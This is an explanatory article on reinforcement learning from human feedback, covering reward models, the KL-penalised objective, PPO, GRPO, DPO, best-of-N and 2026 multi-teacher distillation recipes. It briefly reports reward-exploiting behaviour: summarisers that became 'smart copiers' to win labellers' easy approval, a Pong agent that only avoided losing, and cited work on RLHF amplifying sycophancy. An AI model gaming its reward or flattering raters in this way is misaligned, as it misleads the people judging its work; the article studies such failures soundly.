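# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step in building general-purpose language models

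## What does a pre-trained language model lack?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two or more outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones people will prefer, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, apply RLHF late in training. By then a model can already produce grammatical, well-informed text on almost any subject, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. This shortcoming comes from pre-training, the first and by far the largest part of its training.

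### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pre-training, the training program runs through a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually follows more probable. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so pre-training amounts to making human-written text as probable as possible. To generate text, the program usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs.

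In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert says that language models are usually pre-trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from the web, books, code and documents. Laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they use.

Nobody labels this text or specifies what the model should learn from it. But a model can predict the word after "water boils at sea level at" only if its parameters somehow hold the fact, and it predicts the last line of a worked sum better if they hold something like arithmetic. Pre-training on trillions of tokens therefore gives a model command of language, much factual knowledge and many skills that no one trained for separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions, as Fortune (2022) noted.

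After pre-training, the model is called a base model, and it tends to continue whatever text it is given. Lambert illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models could supply the fact, but the base model lacked a consistent tendency to treat the words as a question, answer it and stop.

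The problem is clearer with requests than with unfinished sentences. According to Fortune, GPT-3 might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. Those phrases are a sensible prediction, since such a line on the web could easily come from a list of classroom exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to distinguish predicting the next word from doing the user's task.

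*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was shown a short piece of Python code and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, A to D, and chose none of them. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so it had the ability but did not use it reliably.

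Users could partly get around this by putting a few worked examples before the request, or by formatting the prompt as a question followed by "A:". Lambert also notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mixture of training text. But the prompt's format does not determine which answer the model gives. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described the pre-training text as containing correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and contradictory statements. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting whatever comes next in a document, even when it is a mistake.

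### Imitation, then preference

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In its classic form it has two stages, which makes three stages in all.

The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or choose good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate these answers. It still trains by predicting the next token, but on a small collection of text in which a helpful answer always follows a request. After SFT, the model generally answers a question instead of following it with more questions.

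The next stage is training on preferences. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one they like best. A reward model learns from these records, called preference data, to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI put both stages at under 2% of the computation and data that pre-training took, and suggested that they mostly "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had.

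*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why developers do not stop at training a model to imitate example text. This training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model also has to assign probability to every example in the collection, including the poor ones. And although it trains on text that people wrote, in use it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can lead to situations the examples never covered.

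Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also observes that a model learning from annotators' examples is limited by how well the best annotators write, but that the same annotators can usefully compare two answers that are better than anything they would have written themselves.

### Why a comparison is easier to give

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. In one, the Apollo program culminates in a successful lunar landing and astronauts collect samples. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. Almost anyone can tell at a glance which explanation suits the child, but writing the second one from scratch takes more effort and some talent.

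Writing a formula that picks out a good explanation is harder still. A formula that rewarded short words, for example, would also reward plenty of bad explanations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, traced the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Summarisation had such a formula in ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues considered it a rough proxy and cited earlier findings that it tracks human judgement poorly. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's choices, called preference data, as a stand-in because nobody can write down what people want from an answer.

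### From backflips to instructions

Learning from human reactions is older than modern language models. Lambert's history begins with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to the large neural networks of the time. It focused on behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define. For example, a programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward something else.

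In their set-up, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices and then scored the agent continuously, which would have been too expensive for people to do.

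On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method beat ordinary training on one driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers made those 900 comparisons themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well hired raters would have done.

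When the researchers in these experiments collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies never ended.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The first task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations. After training on only 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time, depending on the style.

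Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models had become "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. The labellers preferred these summaries to the ones people had written. The researchers suspected that the labellers were taking a shortcut, because the instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is accurate and quick to check, and the labellers seem to have rewarded what was easy to verify. They also often disagreed with the researchers. On summaries, the two groups chose the same option out of four only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among the researchers themselves and 25% by chance.

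A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and repeatedly checking agreement. Labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, though this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because they were choosing between two summaries, where chance gives 50%. The team used about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples.

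This is the clearest early evidence that training on comparisons can make a model better than the examples it imitates. However, the human-written summaries were the ones Reddit users had attached to their own posts, which is not a high standard. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their advantage, though a larger model still won about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

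In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by applying the same procedure to GPT-3, using requests from OpenAI's customers. Close to half of the requests were for open-ended writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

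### New tasks and sensitive ones

The aim changed with InstructGPT from summarising text to building a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant will meet requests that no labeller ever saw, and collecting human feedback on every possible task would cost far too much. The hope is therefore for cross-task generalisation, meaning improvement on kinds of task that were absent or rare in the fine-tuning data. This is a stronger property than handling new material within a familiar task. The Reddit summariser of Stiennon and colleagues also did well on news articles, but it was still summarising. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, which made up such a tiny part of its fine-tuning data that the task itself was close to new.

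Some requests to a general-purpose model fall in a sensitive domain, a field such as medicine, mental health or law where errors do serious harm and users often cannot spot them. A wrong dose in a well-written paragraph looks like a right one, and the person usually asked because they did not know the answer. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the invented facts in their summaries were low-risk and easy to notice, but that the mistakes of more capable systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous. OpenAI advised great care when using GPT-4 in high-stakes contexts, with measures ranging from human review to not using the model there at all.

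The case for comparisons is also weaker in sensitive domains. Judging answers is easier than writing them only if the labeller can recognise errors, and a labeller without medical training may well choose the more reassuring of two answers about chest pain. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This excludes uninformed judgements, but presumably also leaves the model with less feedback on those subjects.

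### Preferred, correct, and correct every time

People who call a model "better" after RLHF may mean different things, and evidence that it is better in one sense is often weak evidence that it is better in another.

An answer is preferred if a judge picks it over an alternative. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about a goldfish. Many questions do have a right answer, and for those a preference is at best an indirect sign of which answer is right. For example, when asked about the list C, InstructGPT replied in fluent prose that the list stores the values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs. Most readers would surely prefer that reply to four exam options, though Ouyang and colleagues point out that it is not quite correct.

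Judging correctness requires a standard other than the judge's preference, such as an answer key, a source document or an expert's finding, so Ouyang and colleagues measured correctness separately from preference. They counted invented details in tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They acknowledged that these measures capture only a small part of truthfulness. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and offered a paragraph of theories, some of which it attributed to unnamed experts.

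A model is consistently correct if it answers a question correctly on every run and in every reasonable wording. A test that asks each question once does not measure this. A model that scores 90% on such a test in medicine may answer nine questions in ten correctly every time and the tenth incorrectly every time. A warning about the topics it gets wrong would then protect users. But the model may instead answer each question correctly on nine runs out of ten, in which case no topic would be safe. If the runs are independent, the chance that ten people asking the same question all get a right answer is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. Testers have to ask the same questions many times to find out which case holds.

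## How are human judgements turned into training?

InstructGPT is a useful example of the method because Ouyang and colleagues published the details of each stage. They compiled separate sets of about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning set needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses at that stage.

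### Collecting the judgements

Many of the prompts came from customers who were trying out an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. Training that early model required written instructions, and few people were sending these to GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first batch. The contractors' prompts make up almost 90% of the SFT set and a fifth of the reward-model set. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user, filtered out personal information, and tested the finished model on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

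The researchers chose their 40 or so contractors with a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The criteria did not include professional knowledge of medicine or law.

To collect preference data, the researchers showed a contractor four to nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking saves time because a single ranking of nine answers gives up to 36 comparisons, one for each pair not marked as a tie.

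The rankings also depended on the instructions. For the training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In the high-stakes areas of therapy, medical advice and legal advice, a much more helpful answer was not to win if it was even slightly less truthful or more harmful. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that gave truthfulness less weight than the evaluation did.

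### From choices to scores

The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its last layer, which normally gives the probabilities of the next token, with one that outputs a single number: the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The model trains only on comparisons, so it needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

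P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the answers written by the contractors averaged 0.

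Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs. If the model already scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by two points, the loss is 2.13. Each training step adjusts the parameters to bring the average down, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

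A single judgement on a pair doesn't show how close the choice was, and the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. A model that sees the same judgements repeatedly can therefore memorise them. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for more than one pass through the data made predictions on new comparisons clearly worse. Even a single pass had this effect when they shuffled the pairs and treated each one separately, so they had to process all the pairs from one ranking together.

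The procedure also assumes that a function giving each output a number can capture what users want, and that a model can learn to approximate this function (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). The Bradley-Terry model adds the assumption that the probability of preferring one output to another is a fixed function of the gap between their numbers. Under Bradley-Terry, if people prefer C to B 73% of the time and B to A 73% of the time, they should prefer C to A 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that mostly prefers C to B, B to A and A to C. It also cannot distinguish a group in which each person prefers B to A 73% of the time from one in which 73% of people always prefer B and 27% always prefer A.

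The gap between two answers' rewards also reflects how often people prefer one to the other, not how much harm the worse one could do. If only a few labellers notice a wrong dose, the right and wrong answers get similar rewards, however dangerous the error is.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

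### What the policy should become

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, π, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training only maximised average reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give another reason not to maximise reward alone, which is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from.

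Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, which for InstructGPT is the model after SFT. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely give. The weight β sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

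π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt asks the starting model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model always gives one of three answers. Answer A reads like an encyclopedia entry, B is simpler but still uses hard words, and C suits the child.

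| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

At β = 1, C goes from the least likely answer to the most likely, but the model still gives A or B almost half the time. This mixture scores higher than the alternatives once the penalty is subtracted from the reward. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39. The mixture gives an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a score of 1.03. At β = 0.25, the penalty is so weak that the model answers C about 97% of the time and loses most of its variety.

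*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short, line-by-line proof. Rearranging the solution gives r = β log(π∗/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π∗). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π∗, so the objective is highest there.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The starting model serves as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also applies the formula to rewards that come from checking whether an answer is correct, rather than from human feedback.

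The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero, whatever its reward or the value of β. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but very unlikely answers are still hard to make common. At β = 1, raising an answer from one in a billion to about even odds requires a reward about 21 points higher than those of the alternatives. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap that wide means that raters would choose an alternative over that answer only about once in a billion comparisons.

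A smaller β lowers this requirement, but the model still has to produce an answer before training can reward it. InstructGPT's run produced 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts, or around eight per prompt. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing would turn up at least once in eight attempts only about 8% of the time. What the model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others, so a rare kind of answer can become more common as training proceeds. Even so, it helps a great deal if good answers are fairly common at the start, which is one reason for doing SFT first.

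### PPO: learning by trial

Nobody can compute π∗ directly, because Z(x) is a sum over answers of every length, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens alone. Training also cannot use ordinary backpropagation from the reward to the model's parameters, because choosing a token is a discrete step. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only a sample of the model's answers and a score for each.

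Lambert notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a simpler setting than most reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation the system faces next. Here the model answers a prompt and receives one reward for the whole answer, and then the episode ends.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. One round of its training went as follows:

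1. The policy wrote 512 answers to prompts from the reinforcement learning set.
2. The reward model scored each complete answer, and the program subtracted the KL penalty token by token, charging β × log(π/π_ref) for each token in the answer.
3. A value model, which began as a copy of the reward model, predicted how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onwards. The amount by which the outcome beat the prediction is called the advantage.
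4. The program made tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The prediction in step 3 serves as a baseline that reduces noise in the updates. A response that earns a reward of 2 is worth reinforcing if the policy usually earns 0 on that prompt, but not if it usually earns 2. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, explain that subtracting such a baseline makes the updates much less erratic without changing their average direction.

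The advantages describe the policy that wrote the answers, so they become unreliable once the policy has changed much. PPO therefore limits each round. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and a is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ·a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·a)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, PPO gains nothing by raising it past 0.12 in that round. The clip limits movement within a round, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pre-training text into these updates, to protect skills that the feedback did not cover.

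According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), PPO approximates π∗ when the model is flexible enough and training runs nearly to convergence. InstructGPT's run lasted 500 rounds with β = 0.02. At that β, the formula for π∗ multiplies an answer's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, for every extra point of reward. The run presumably stopped far short of this, in which case both the penalty and the run's length restrained the model.

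PPO trains on the reward model's scores, not directly on the human choices, so it inherits every assumption built into the reward model. It also assumes that rewards can be averaged. Apart from the penalty, a policy that scores 2 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest counts the same as one that always scores 1, though someone asking about a drug interaction would probably prefer one to the other.

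### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

PPO needs four models: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

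advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If A, B and C formed a group, their rewards would have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Every token in A would get an advantage of −1.22, every token in B 0, and every token in C +1.22. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but applies the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

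DeepSeek first tested GRPO on mathematics, using a reward model trained on checks of whether answers were correct, so those results are weak evidence about human preferences. The company later used GRPO for a general-purpose model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the method with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving benchmark results.

The quality of the group estimate depends on group size and on how much the rewards vary (*OR Else*, 2026). If every answer gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. *OR Else* also describes Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that addresses a bias towards longer answers. This bias arises partly because the original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a bad answer is penalised less when the answer is long.

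GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, which suits reward models because they learned from comparisons of that kind. But it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for those answers, which removes the scale of the differences between them. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, although under Bradley-Terry people would be almost indifferent between answers only 0.01 apart. GRPO in effect gives a prompt on which people have almost no preference as much weight as one on which they largely agree, so its target is not exactly π∗.

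### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same formula makes it possible to skip the reward model. They started from the rearranged solution, which expresses the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The obstacle is Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

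loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The moon-landing example shows that the substitution works. At β = 1, training raised the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.53, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.97. The probability of A fell from 0.50 to 0.18, which gives −1.03. These logarithms differ by 2, which equals the gap between the two answers' rewards. Anyone who has the trained policy and the starting model can therefore recover the rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt.

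DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. In experiments without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. DPO takes much less computation than PPO because it needs no value model and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These differences are modest, and they come from tests that DPO's inventors ran on models of at most 6 billion parameters. The results show that DPO can compete with PPO on such tasks, but not which is better for a large general-purpose model.

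DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumptions as a reward model but applies them directly to the policy. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. If every recorded judgement of a pair favours the same answer, as always happens when the pair was judged only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β.

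The comparisons are also fixed in advance, so people never judge the new kinds of answer that the policy starts to give. *DeepSeekMath* provides indirect evidence that this matters. It compared fine-tuning a model on correct answers to mathematics problems from the starting model with fine-tuning it on correct answers from the policy as it improved. The two approaches did about equally well early on, but answers from the improving policy gave clearly better results later. The experiment involved neither DPO nor human preferences, but the same reasoning probably applies.

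### Best-of-N: selection without training

A reward model can improve answers without any change to the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In the example, the user gets C whenever it is among the N answers. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16, which is about the same as training at β = 0.25. Again, an answer that the model never writes cannot be selected, and selection can make an answer at most N times as likely as before.

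Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N favours answers by their rank among the model's possible answers, whereas the KL formula uses the size of the reward. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, best-of-N would make the same selections. It therefore does not depend on the Bradley-Terry curve accurately describing how strongly people prefer one answer to another. But it assumes that everyone shares a single ranking, and it relies on the very top of that ranking, where an answer may appear only because the reward model overrated it.

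The drawback is the computation needed to write N answers to every request. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers, and they considered the method impractical even for moderate N. Developers can instead generate the extra answers only during training, use the reward model to pick the best ones, and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as the most basic RLHF technique.

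## Where does human feedback come in when models are built today?

InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and a single run of PPO followed. Developers have since added stages, repeated them, and handed much of the judging to automatic checks or other models. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) think that post-training recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before.

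### From one pass to many stages

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, was trained with human feedback in repeated rounds instead of a single pass. After SFT, each round used rejection sampling and then PPO. Repeating the process lets people judge the kinds of answers the latest model gives. Meta trained two reward models on people's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single score would hide the conflict between the two, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both helpful and unsafe.

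Llama 3, released a year later, went through six rounds of post-training without PPO. Each round consisted of SFT on answers from rejection sampling, followed by DPO. Human choices influenced the model through the reward model, which filtered the answers for SFT, and through the pairs used for DPO.

The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024 after training it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term its developers coined. In RLVR a program supplies the reward, for example by comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on its code. Lambert puts Tülu 3's preference data at about a million pairs, ten times as many as InstructGPT's, but OpenAI's GPT-4o made most of the judgements. People mainly contributed by choosing prompts and preparing problems with known answers.

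In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR the central part of training. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, with no SFT, and used the resulting model to give the main model its initial reasoning behaviour. The main model then went through a short SFT stage, a long run of RLVR on reasoning problems, SFT on its own best answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. That round added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so learned preferences were introduced late and mainly affected ordinary conversation.

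The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 (December 2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR. For its reasoning version, the developers made preference pairs by treating a large model's answer as preferred over a much smaller model's, without anyone judging the individual pairs. Lambert reports that the RLVR run for the follow-up, Olmo 3.1, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and that the model was still improving when the team had to stop. A run that long needs a great many rewards, and automatic checks supply them far more cheaply than people could.

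### Specialists merged into one model

When one run of reinforcement learning mixes many kinds of task, gains in one area eventually reduce performance in another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect and proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation as a remedy.

Developers first train several specialist models, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own field, such as mathematics, coding or safety. A general model, the student, then answers prompts from all the fields. For each prompt, the specialist in that field serves as the teacher. The teacher doesn't write an answer. It computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been under its own distribution, and this gives every token an advantage:

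advantage of a token = log(π_teacher / π_student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. If the two agree, the advantage is zero. Because each token gets its own advantage, the signal is far more detailed than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which often gives a single reward to an answer of thousands of tokens. The student also trains on its own text, including its mistakes.

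On average, these updates reduce KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher). RLHF uses the same measure as a penalty to keep a model near its starting point, but here reducing it moves the student towards a teacher. A teacher trained by RLHF approximates π∗, the ideal policy for its reward, so a student that learns from it moves towards π∗ without using a reward model. The student can also pick up the reward model's errors.

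MiMo-V2-Flash roughly matched its best teachers in mathematics and coding. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the best teacher. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a model judges the answers, its score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. The fall is a single result, but it came on a task with no answer key.

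Other developers soon used the method on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten teachers, a step that entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. To make the updates less noisy, DeepSeek compares student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of only on the token the student chose. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, also describes using more than ten teachers, in two rounds. After the first round, NVIDIA trained new teachers starting from the improved student.

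In NVIDIA's results, distillation closed 80% of the gap between student and teacher on a test of avoiding invented answers, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA attributes the weaker result to the reasoning teacher having learned from material the student had never seen. The student rarely produced that kind of reasoning, so the teacher had little to reinforce. RLHF has the same difficulty with answers that the starting model almost never gives.

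With a short round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation, the student scored 46.7 instead of 35.3 on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, but the extra step made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Teachers also need to resemble the student. In one experiment in *MOPD* (2026), replacing the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

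The method of merging specialist models was still in use in late 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) one of seven, and *Micius-Flash* (2026), from November, one of four. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used the method for only one of its two newest models. In Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, the merging stage trains the model only to agree with its specialist teachers, with no separate reward from a person, a judge or a test. Any human preferences must therefore reach the merged model through those teachers or through earlier training.

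Two other models from 2026 were trained differently. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a single model trained with reinforcement learning first for reasoning, then for multi-step work with tools, and then for general use. It is only a partial exception, because a final stage of on-policy distillation used earlier versions of the model as teachers to recover skills lost in previous stages.

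Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1 and merged them by supervised fine-tuning. The specialists generated answers, the developers filtered those answers, and the merged model learned to imitate the ones that remained. A light round of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced needless refusals.

### Who or what supplies the reward

All five of these models learned from more than one kind of reward. Rewards for tasks with a checkable answer mostly come from verifiers, and the models differ more in how they were rewarded on open-ended tasks.

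| Model | Reward on checkable tasks | Reward on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Programs and a model judge, using known solutions | A model judge with written rubrics and reference answers |
| DeepSeek V4 | Rules and test cases | The model itself as judge, with rubrics and a few human annotations |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mostly automatic verifiers | A model judge that compares two answers, sometimes by written principles |
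| GLM-5 | Judge models and other evaluation systems | Rules, reward models and model judges |
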